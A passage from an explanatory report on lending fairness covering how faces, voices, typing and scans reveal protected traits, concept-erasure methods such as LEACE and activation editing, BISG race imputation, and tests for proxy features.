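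Replacing a speaker's voice with a synthetic one does not hide personal information in the words. If Ruth mentions her late husband, anyone who hears the synthetic version can still learn that she is a widow.

### Faces and loan outcomes

The best-known evidence that faces predict repayment comes from Prosper, an American lending website where borrowers could add a photograph to their loan requests. Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) found that people who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get a loan, had better credit scores and defaulted less often.

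According to International Business Times' *Creditworthiness may be linked to looks*, the researchers used more than 6,800 applications, 2,579 loans and 12,200 photographs. They paid 25 people to rate each borrower's trustworthiness from one to five based on the photograph alone. Borrowers who looked untrustworthy were 7% more likely to default than comparable borrowers who looked trustworthy. For example, if 20% of the trustworthy-looking group defaulted, 21.4% of the other group would. Rice Business' *Trust Me On This* reports that the most trustworthy-looking fifth of borrowers were offered interest rates half a percentage point lower.

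The raters reacted to whole photographs, so their scores could reflect a borrower's age, race, clothes or grooming. The study therefore doesn't establish that a face reveals character. Rice Business lists grooming and facial expression among the possible explanations, and notes that appearance is often a misleading guide to personality.

The default figures also cover only people whom lenders had chosen to fund. If lenders were stricter with borrowers who looked untrustworthy, those who still got loans were probably better credit risks in other ways, and the true link between looks and default could be larger than the study found. The ratings came from people, whereas a face-scoring model trained on defaults could use anything in the picture that predicted default, including sex and skin colour.

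Pacific Standard's *Need a Loan?* describes a study of small loans, averaging about $700, in which lenders treated borrowers who were one standard deviation more attractive as if they were asking for $60 less. Lenders also favoured lighter-skinned and slimmer people, but the researchers found no evidence that appearance predicted default. A model trained to copy those lenders' choices would learn their preference for light skin, while one trained on repayment would be less likely to.

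### Race in medical images

People can see roughly what a face reveals about race, so they can guess what a model might learn from it, but they can't do this with medical scans. In *Reading Race*, Gichoya and colleagues (2021) trained standard image-recognition models on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race. The models learned to predict race from several kinds of scan, and still did so on images from other hospitals. The X-ray results mentioned earlier come from this study. In the version published in 2022, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Clinical experts couldn't tell patients' race from the same images.

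The researchers checked whether the models were picking up differences in build or illness. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patterns of disease and breast density each reached 0.61, so none of these came close to explaining the result.

To find where the signal was, the researchers then cropped the images, added noise and filtered out either the broad shapes or the fine detail. The models could still predict race from what remained, so the signal was not confined to any single region or level of detail. This is another example of redundant encoding, here within a single image.

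Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found that technical settings for taking and processing X-rays affect models' predictions of race. Some of the signal may therefore come from how hospitals image different patients rather than from their bodies. Adjusting for those differences also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

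Researchers also disagree about how much the finding implies. Gichoya and colleagues warned that if a model misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, radiologists could not tell from the images. But they had trained their models to predict race, and a model trained to find disease might ignore it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that recovering race from a diagnostic model's internal features isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. Similarly, being able to infer a protected attribute from voice embeddings doesn't establish that a credit model uses it.

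### Typing, touch and mouse movements

Typing data record when a person presses and releases each key. Software calculates how long each key stays down and how long the typist takes to reach the next one, often for particular pairs of letters. These timings don't depend on what the person writes, so redacting the text would not remove them.

The survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) describes a study by Pentel that used keyboard and mouse records collected between 2011 and 2017. The best of five algorithms predicted both sex and age group from typing with an F-score of 0.73. The F-score combines the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it with the share of the group's members that the model finds. Guessing between two groups of equal size would score about 0.5. People aged 16 to 29 typed faster than any other age group.

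*Could We Distinguish Child Users from Adults Using Keystroke Dynamics?* (2015) reported a higher figure, using typing to separate children under 15 from older users with more than 90% accuracy. This result is less relevant to lending because few loan applicants are under 15. The study proposed collecting similar data on handheld devices and suggested that mouse movements might add information about age. Results from physical keyboards may not carry over to loan apps, where people type with their thumbs and the phone corrects their mistakes.

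A score of 0.73 is too low to identify anyone's age with confidence, but it would add to what a lender can infer. Suppose a typing model flags 73% of applicants over 62 and 27% of everyone else. Ruth's old phone alone implied a 43% chance that she was over 62. If the model flags her typing, and the two clues are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, and the chance becomes 67%.

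### Identity checks and credit scores

A voice check at a bank compares two embeddings to decide whether they come from the same person, while a credit model predicts whether that person will repay. The same embedding could serve both purposes, so a lender that collects voices for security already holds data that reveal its customers' sex, though it doesn't necessarily use them for credit. The known cases of scoring are those described earlier: Vexi's typing data, Sub-K's pilot with recorded conversations, and the voice and video model that Lendsqr is developing. Feng and colleagues state that their trait-prediction models should not be used for eligibility decisions, and most of the models have a licence that forbids inferring a legally protected class.

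People have long judged borrowers by face and voice. Lenders on Prosper looked at borrowers' photographs. In hundreds of test calls described in WashU's *Linguistic profiling*, the linguist John Baugh found that loan officers were among those who made snap judgements about callers based on dialect.

Identity checks that play no part in the credit score can also treat groups unequally. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested Microsoft's commercial speaker-recognition service and open-source models on matched recordings. Their average accuracy in identifying the speaker was 78% for white speakers, 70% for Latinx speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. A customer the software fails to recognise may have to prove her identity another way or abandon the application, and a lender that audits only its credit model would miss this problem.

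## Can group information be erased from a model's embeddings?

Developers can alter embeddings so that simple models can no longer predict a person's group from them, but more flexible models usually still can. Methods designed to prevent flexible models from doing so hide more group information, but they also remove more useful information, and their guarantees depend on assumptions that credit data probably don't meet.

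A lender can't delete sex or race from an embedding the way it would delete a field from a table. Concept erasure changes the embedding itself, or the network that produces it, whereas redacting text or disguising a voice changes the data before the network processes it. To use concept erasure, a developer needs a sample of people whose group is known.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

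One method trains three networks together. An encoder turns text into an embedding. A classifier uses the embedding to predict the outcome the developer wants, and an "adversary" uses it to guess the writer's group. Training improves the adversary's guesses while adjusting the encoder to make them worse. The encoder and the main classifier minimise

error of the main prediction − λ × error of the adversary's guess

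where λ sets how much weight the developer puts on hiding the group. If the two groups are the same size and the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, the embedding appears to contain no group information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether that appearance is reliable. Credit scoring was one of their motivating examples, but they found no suitable public credit data and used tweets instead. The main task was to predict either whether a tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the writer's group from the embeddings.

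In the test on race and sentiment, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, but the new classifier was right 56.0% of the time on the same tweets and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other tests had similar results.

| Attribute (main task) | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment) | 64.5% | 56.0% |
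| Race (mentions) | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Sex (mentions) | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, under 35 or older (mentions) | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The race labels were estimates based on writers' locations and wording, so "race" here largely means dialect.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy at identifying race from a sentiment model's embeddings fell to 54.8%, but no method removed the information completely. More information leaked when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as group and default often are in lending. In that case, a new classifier identified race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training.

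One likely reason for the failure is that training adjusts the encoder only against the adversary's current settings. The adversary can be at 50% because the encoder has just changed, not because the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets whose race label the new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words. They suggest that training had updated those words too seldom to remove their link with a group. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use the adversary's final score as evidence of erasure. (Disguised voices raised the same problem, because classifiers retrained on them recovered sex and accent.)

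### Removing one gender direction from word embeddings

Another approach is to find the direction in the embedding that represents the group and remove it. Early work did this for word embeddings, which assign a list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a rough gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took the embedding of each gender-neutral word, such as "nurse", and removed the part that lay along such a direction. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in one coordinate, which a user could drop.

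Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found that both methods left most of the gender information in place. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations of 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second. A classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second.

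The information survived because words that were close together in the embedding stayed close together. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A credit model that learned to mark down applicants who mention one of these jobs could therefore also mark down those who mention the others, even though the data doesn't include anyone's sex.

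### Linear erasure, from INLP to LEACE

The difference between "he" and "she" is only one guess at where gender lies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, searched for the relevant directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, which scores each person with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, to predict the group. Its weights w define a direction.
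2. Remove that direction from every embedding x by replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until classifiers do no better than guessing.

One round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) isn't enough because several directions can each capture part of the group difference. But every round also removes a dimension that may hold other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relationships between words less.

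A linear classifier's score has the form a + w·x, so its average within a group depends only on that group's average embedding. If both groups have the same average embedding, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. The usual measures of prediction error are convex, so replacing the varied scores within each group with their average never increases the expected error. Giving everyone the same score would therefore do at least as well as any linear classifier. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that linear classifiers can't beat a constant guess if, and only if, the groups' average embeddings are equal.

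LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes those averages equal in one calculation:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part correlated with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding.

An example with two coordinates shows why the change is so small. Groups A and B are the same size. Group A averages +1 on the first coordinate and group B averages −1, while both average 0 on the second. Across both groups, the first coordinate has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

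Setting the first coordinate to zero would equalise the group averages. An applicant at (3, 2) would move to (0, 2), and the average squared change over all applicants would be 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second, so the same applicant moves to (1.6, 2). The group averages are still equal, because the second coordinate averages 0 in both groups, but the average squared change is only 2 − 0.8² = 1.36.

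Many edits can cancel the difference between the groups' average embeddings. LEACE uses the correlations between coordinates to do this while limiting how far the embeddings move. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant can equalize the averages with a smaller mean squared change.

The researchers tested LEACE on short professional biographies, using embeddings from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. A lender would normally fit its credit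 model after erasure, so 0.158 is probably the more relevant figure.

### What linear erasure can't see

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, u and v, each equal to 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. People belong to group A if u and v differ and to group B if they match, a rule called exclusive-or.

| u | v | Group | u + v − 2uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
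| 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | B | 0 |

Both groups average (0.5, 0.5). LEACE finds no difference to remove and returns the embedding unchanged. A logistic regression on u and v gives everyone a 50% chance of being in A. Yet the formula in the last column, which multiplies u by v, identifies everyone's group correctly. A decision tree could represent the same rule by splitting on u and then splitting each branch on v. (A hand-picked cut-off on u + v would classify three of the four combinations correctly. LEACE's guarantee covers the expected error of linear scores, not the accuracy of every cut-off.)

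Real embeddings aren't this extreme, but much of what they reveal can be nonlinear. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, erasing attributes such as high cheekbones. On people left out of the fitting, linear attackers had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

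The linear attackers scored slightly above 0.5 because LEACE equalises the averages only in the data used to fit it. A linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 on those data by construction, so a lender that tests on them learns nothing about new applicants. LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear models, so it doesn't apply to credit models built with gradient boosting.

### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

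Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method could hide group membership from every nonlinear model without damaging the rest of the embedding, unless the developer knew in detail how the data were generated. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described the problem as largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information an edited embedding can retain if the group cannot be predicted from it at all. The maximum is H(X|A), the uncertainty that remains about the original embedding X once the group A is known. This limit assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, each found in only one group.

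Suppose applicants have four equally common embeddings: older with steady income, older with erratic income, younger with steady income and younger with erratic income. Identifying an applicant's embedding takes two bits. Age accounts for one of them, so perfectly erasing age leaves at most one bit. A lender could reach that limit by merging the two steady-income embeddings into one value and the two erratic-income embeddings into another, which hides age but keeps whether income is steady.

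But merging "older, steady" with "younger, erratic", and "older, erratic" with "younger, steady", would hide age equally well and also keep one bit. A credit model could no longer tell steady incomes from erratic ones. The limit measures only how much information survives, and that information may not be what a lender needs.

The limit also cannot be reached when the groups are distributed differently. If 80% of younger applicants but 50% of older ones have steady incomes, merging by income would leave a clue to age. To hide it, the lender could randomly relabel 30 of every 80 younger applicants with steady incomes as having erratic ones. That would make the groups look identical but put the relabeled applicants at a disadvantage.

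The same paper tested its method on gender in word embeddings and on religion in OpenAI embeddings of online comments. The method leaked less about these attributes than existing linear and nonlinear methods did, and it kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. But it had to estimate the distribution of embeddings from a finite sample, so the proof of perfect erasure doesn't strictly apply to these results.

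Other methods train a new encoder. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a method that penalises any dependence on the group that a family of smooth functions can detect. The encoder may lose useful features if it trains too little before erasure begins, and may learn patterns too complicated for the smooth functions to constrain if it trains too long.

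*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns the original embedding into a new one, and the decoder has to reconstruct the original from the new embedding and the person's group. Since the decoder gets the group separately, the new embedding doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty during training discourages any remaining dependence on the group.

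Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new embedding is independent of the group, the embedding hides the group from every possible model and keeps as much other information as any such embedding can. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group. Credit data would often violate that assumption, because income, debt and length of credit history differ between groups. They acknowledge that in such cases no embedding can both erase the group completely and keep everything worth keeping. In their simulations, small violations caused only small losses.

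On BERT embeddings of the professional biographies, their method reduced gender prediction to about 56% accuracy, which they treat as roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. On embeddings from Meta's LLaMA, their method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but classifiers could still predict gender with 63% accuracy.

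### When the groups default at different rates

Even perfect erasure of group information makes default predictions less accurate if group membership is related to default. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a lower limit on the resulting error.

Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B default. A lender predicts defaults using a representation that contains no information about group membership. The representation has the same distribution in both groups, so the model must flag the same share, q, of each.

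If a model flags a share q of a group and a share d actually defaults, at least |q − d| of its predictions for that group are wrong. The two error rates therefore add up to at least

|0.20 − q| + |q − 0.10| ≥ 0.10

whatever q is. In general, the sum can't be smaller than the difference between the default rates. The table shows the lowest possible errors for several values of q.

| Share flagged in each group | Lowest error rate in A | Lowest error rate in B | Sum |
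|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The limit would matter for a model that could otherwise predict default almost perfectly, but credit models are far less accurate. Approving everyone produces errors summing to 0.30, and the Taiwanese card models described earlier were barely more accurate than that. Hiding the group might therefore add few yes-or-no errors in practice.

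The effect on predicted risks is harder to avoid. If the groups are the same size and the model gets the overall default rate right, it must predict an average of 15% for both, although the actual rate is 20% for A and 10% for B. A lender that sets prices by predicted risk would overcharge B and undercharge A.

He and colleagues also proved that if group and default are associated, a representation can't completely hide the group, predict default, and treat the groups alike among people with the same outcome, all at once. Suppose that before erasure, predicted risk averages 10% for people who repay and 40% for people who default, whichever group they belong to. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, the average predicted risk is 16% for A and 13% for B. One way to close the gap is to subtract three points from everyone in A. But among people who repay, A then averages 7% and B 10%,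 so good borrowers in B look riskier than good borrowers in A, and anyone who knows who repaid can use the score as a clue to the group.

He and colleagues observed this conflict in 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.91 to 0.73, yet attackers who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77. A modified version of LEACE, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, raised the diagnostic AUC to 0.87 with about the same leakage.

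A lender could do the equivalent by equalising averages separately among defaulters and among repayers. Predicted risks would still differ between groups in line with their recorded default rates. Whether a lender should want that depends on its purpose and on whether recorded defaults are a fair measure.

### Editing race and sex inside a language model

A lender that uses a language model to judge applications can edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring.

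They first showed that instructions against bias were fragile. In simple tests, models given such instructions treated otherwise identical résumés about equally, whatever race or sex the names suggested. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

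Their edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race or sex, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and adjust for how much each activation normally varies. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model processes a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

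For example, if one group averages 5 along the direction and the other averages 3, the edit sets everyone's value to 4. The researchers applied the edit for both race and sex, at every layer and to every word or word fragment. In preliminary tests, setting the value to zero instead left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points, and typically to less than 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The researchers had found the race direction without using colleges, so it apparently captured something broader than names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

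Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions and did not test whether a classifier could still recover race from the edited activations. Their result is therefore evidence that the models stopped using information about race in these tests, which may be enough for a lender worried about unequal decisions. It does not show that the edit erased the information from the activations.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success than Karvonen and Marks in transferring such edits between tasks. They located race in a Gemma model's activations during university admissions decisions, then used the result to edit hiring decisions. This cut their measure of bias by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67. In LLaMA 3.2, edits transferred between settings did not reduce bias meaningfully. Nguyen and Tan concluded that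 models represent race differently for different decisions. Karvonen and Marks may have had better results because they tested larger models or because they drew their directions from a varied set of scenarios.

In the loan experiment described earlier, Tripathy and Buckmann strengthened the demographic direction instead of neutralising it. This changed the model's decisions, which is evidence that such directions can affect credit decisions, but the unedited model had no racial gap to remove.

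### What would have to hold in credit

The hiring result could carry over to lending only if the lender had access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks found biased decisions in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they could edit activations only in open models. A lender that sends applications to a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit that model's activations.

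The direction would also have to match the clues in real applications. Names and colleges signal race fairly explicitly, but dialect, neighbourhood and Ruth's mention of her late husband might affect other parts of the model. The scenarios used to find the directions included credit decisions, which is encouraging, but the edits covered only two races and two sexes. Age is a matter of degree, and a midpoint between "old" and "young" might not neutralise it. A lender would have to test each trait and each kind of clue separately.

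Edits to embeddings are harder to test in lending than in hiring because the model's predictions also have to match repayment. The hiring experiments used paired résumés that were identical except for the demographic signal, so any gap between them was a mistake. Real loan applicants from different groups also differ in income, debt and default rates, so an edit that closes the gap between paired applications could still make predictions less accurate for real borrowers. Only repayment records could show whether it had.

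Finally, the erasure would have to cover everything that enters the credit decision. If a lender erases age from the embedding of Ruth's message but keeps her pension payments in another column, its credit model can still infer her age. Erasing group information from each source separately isn't enough either. In the exclusive-or example, the group can't be predicted from u or v alone. If u came from an applicant's text and v from a voice recording, even a perfect test would find no group information in either source, but a model that combined them could identify every applicant's group.

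## How can a lender tell that a feature is acting as a proxy?

A lender can test whether its features reveal an applicant's group, and whether its credit model uses that information. The first test is easier, but the usual methods check one feature at a time and miss proxies formed by several features together. The second is closer to what matters to applicants, but researchers developed the methods for small models. Both tests require a sample of people whose group the lender knows or can estimate.

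### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Ruth's lender has her date of birth on file, so it can check directly whether a feature reveals age. Race is harder. American law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Lenders and regulators therefore use imputed demographics, which are estimated probabilities that a person belongs to each group. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with an address:

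P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

The first factor comes from a Census table of surnames. The second is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area.

Suppose Ana Garcia applies for a loan. Say 90% of Garcias are Hispanic, and Ana's neighbourhood is home to 5 of every 100,000 Hispanic Americans and 2 of every 100,000 other Americans. Her surname alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that she is Hispanic. Multiplying by 5/2 for her neighbourhood raises the odds to 22.5 to 1, or a 96% chance.

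Now suppose Ana applies under her married name, Kowalski, and 2% of Kowalskis are Hispanic. The same calculation gives only a 5% chance that she is Hispanic, because the surname is evidence about her husband's ancestry instead of hers.

In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) measured this error among 38 million voters in six southern states who had reported their race. A version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, compared with 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. Leaving out women who shared a surname with a partner of another race cut the gap between the sexes by about half for Asian voters and two-fifths for Hispanic voters.

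BISG also misclassifies 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025). *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that about 10% of voters have a surname that isn't in the Census table. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other. Accuracy varies widely by group. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) reports that, in health records, the version that includes first names has an AUC of 0.94 for identifying Hispanic patients, but only 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

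### How imputation errors distort measured gaps

A lender can assign each applicant to their most likely demographic group, or count each applicant partly in every group, in proportion to the probability that they belong to it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares the two approaches.

In one of their examples, a richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only where people live, and gives each person the most likely label, would label everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B, and would measure a gap of 100 points. Weighting instead counts each person in the richer neighbourhood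 as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and gives the correct gap of 40 points.

Weighting works here because the lender approves A and B at the same rate within each neighbourhood. Suppose it instead approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poorer one.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with likeliest labels | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
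| Favours A within each neighbourhood | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract to estimate race. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group overstated the gaps in loan acceptance between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Labelling only applicants with at least a 90% probability of belonging to one group made the overstatement worse and excluded 63% of applicants.

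A larger sample doesn't fix the problem. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that as the sample grows, the estimate approaches the outcome for people labeled as members of a group, which may differ from the outcome for its actual members.

The direction of the error is also hard to predict in a new setting. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated the racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives those gaps, rounded, as 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with race estimated from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so the true gap could differ from both.

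Xin and colleagues found that imputed race can also overstate a gap. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by imputed race. Mixing the groups would by itself have shrunk the gap to $1.71, since the method labelled about a third of Black voters as white. But the errors also depended on where voters lived. The method probably missed Black voters mostly in whiter areas with cheaper insurance, so those it labelled Black came disproportionately from areas with expensive insurance.

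The same errors affect tests for proxies. If a lender uses BISG to test whether ZIP code is a proxy for race, the test is partly circular, because BISG estimates race partly from addresses.

### Correlation, mutual information and AUC

Once a lender has labels, it can measure how closely each feature is related to the group. Three common measures are correlation, mutual information and AUC. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group, whatever the shape of the relationship. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants, mutual information ranges from 0 to 0.50 (using natural logarithms).

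These measures average over all applicants, so a feature that identifies a few people almost perfectly can still score low. Suppose Ruth pays dues to a pensioners' club. Only 1% of applicants pay them, but 90% of those who do are over 62. The table compares the dues with her old phone, using the earlier figures for phone age.

| | Old phone | Club dues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the feature | 28% | 1% |
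| Share of them over 62 | 43% | 90% |
| Correlation with being over 62 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.52 |

All three measures rank the phone as the stronger proxy. This ranking correctly reflects how much each feature reveals about the lender's applicants as a whole, but it would mislead a lender that wants to know whether its model could single out Ruth.

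Sharma demonstrates another weakness of mutual information with the American census data described earlier. Birth in the United States has more mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander (0.035) than birth in China does (0.008). American birth is a mild clue that someone is not in the group, but it applies to most people in the data. A lender that ranked features by mutual information would look at American birth before birth in China.

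### What lenders do now

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. At most firms, reviewers first read through the list of features to look for protected characteristics and ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive link with creditworthiness. They then check for features that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis".

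Many lenders sort features into green, yellow and red lists. Green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones may not enter a model. Sharma argues that lenders have no good way to decide how strong a correlation should move a feature from one list to another. To support this, Sharma quotes a lawyer who complained to Black and colleagues that regulators have given no "concrete, crispy, guidance", but the lawyer was talking about tests for disparate impact, not proxies.

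The reviews have other gaps. One engineer said that disparate-impact tests of credit models mostly cover race and sex, so a lender might never test how its model treats people of Ruth's age. Lenders also lack an equivalent of BISG for traits such as disability. And because regulators accept BISG, lenders have less reason to ask borrowers for their race, even where they are allowed to.

Gillis found with mortgage data that ordinary inputs can reveal a lot about borrowers' protected attributes. This is a reason to run statistical tests even on models that use only credit data and ordinary application data, though one bank's lawyer saw little value in doing so.

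Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build models, so that nobody can use race as an input. A separate team runs the fairness tests. One engineer described builders who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that revealed the problem. Another lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might infer the demographic information.

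Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the interviewees may have described their employers' practices favourably. The proxy reviews they described check features one at a time, so these reviews would miss most complex proxies.

### Testing a feature's most revealing values

In November 2026, Sharma proposed a "distributional proxy test" that looks at a feature's most revealing values instead of its average relationship with the group. It has three steps:

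1. Divide the feature's values into regions. A yes/no feature has two. For a number such as an account balance, the lender can sort applicants by balance and split them into ten equal parts.
2. Calculate the group's share of the applicants in each region.
3. Flag the feature if the largest of these shares is at least T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. Before the lender looks at the feature, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are π/(1 − π). Evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B, and converting the result into a probability gives T.

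With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, so T is 4.75/5.75, or 0.826. Ruth's club dues exceed that threshold because 90% of the people who pay them are over 62. Her old phone falls well below it because only 43% of the people who have one are over 62. Paying the dues multiplies the odds that someone is over 62 by 36, while having the phone multiplies them by about 3.

A simpler rule, flagging any feature with a region where the group's share reaches 95%, would almost never find proxies for small minorities. It would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, and less than 5 for one that makes up 80%.

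The lender has to choose B. Sharma suggests using features lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would keep the test consistent with current practice, but it would make the leakage lenders already tolerate the standard for new data.

The size of the regions matters too. If each region held one applicant, some region would always have a share of 100%. Large regions can hide small pockets, as can boundaries that split a pocket. Taking the largest of many shares also tends to pick out chance results, so Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate for each region.

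Imputed labels make proxies look weaker than they are. Suppose an imputation method gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging and everyone else a 10% probability. A region where the true share is 95% will then have an average probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Sharma corrects for this by using the same calculation to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.86.

The correction assumes that the imputation errors are unrelated to the feature under test. ZIP code violates that assumption. Any feature linked to marriage, such as a joint account, might also violate it, because BISG makes more errors for women who have taken a husband's surname.

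### How well the test works

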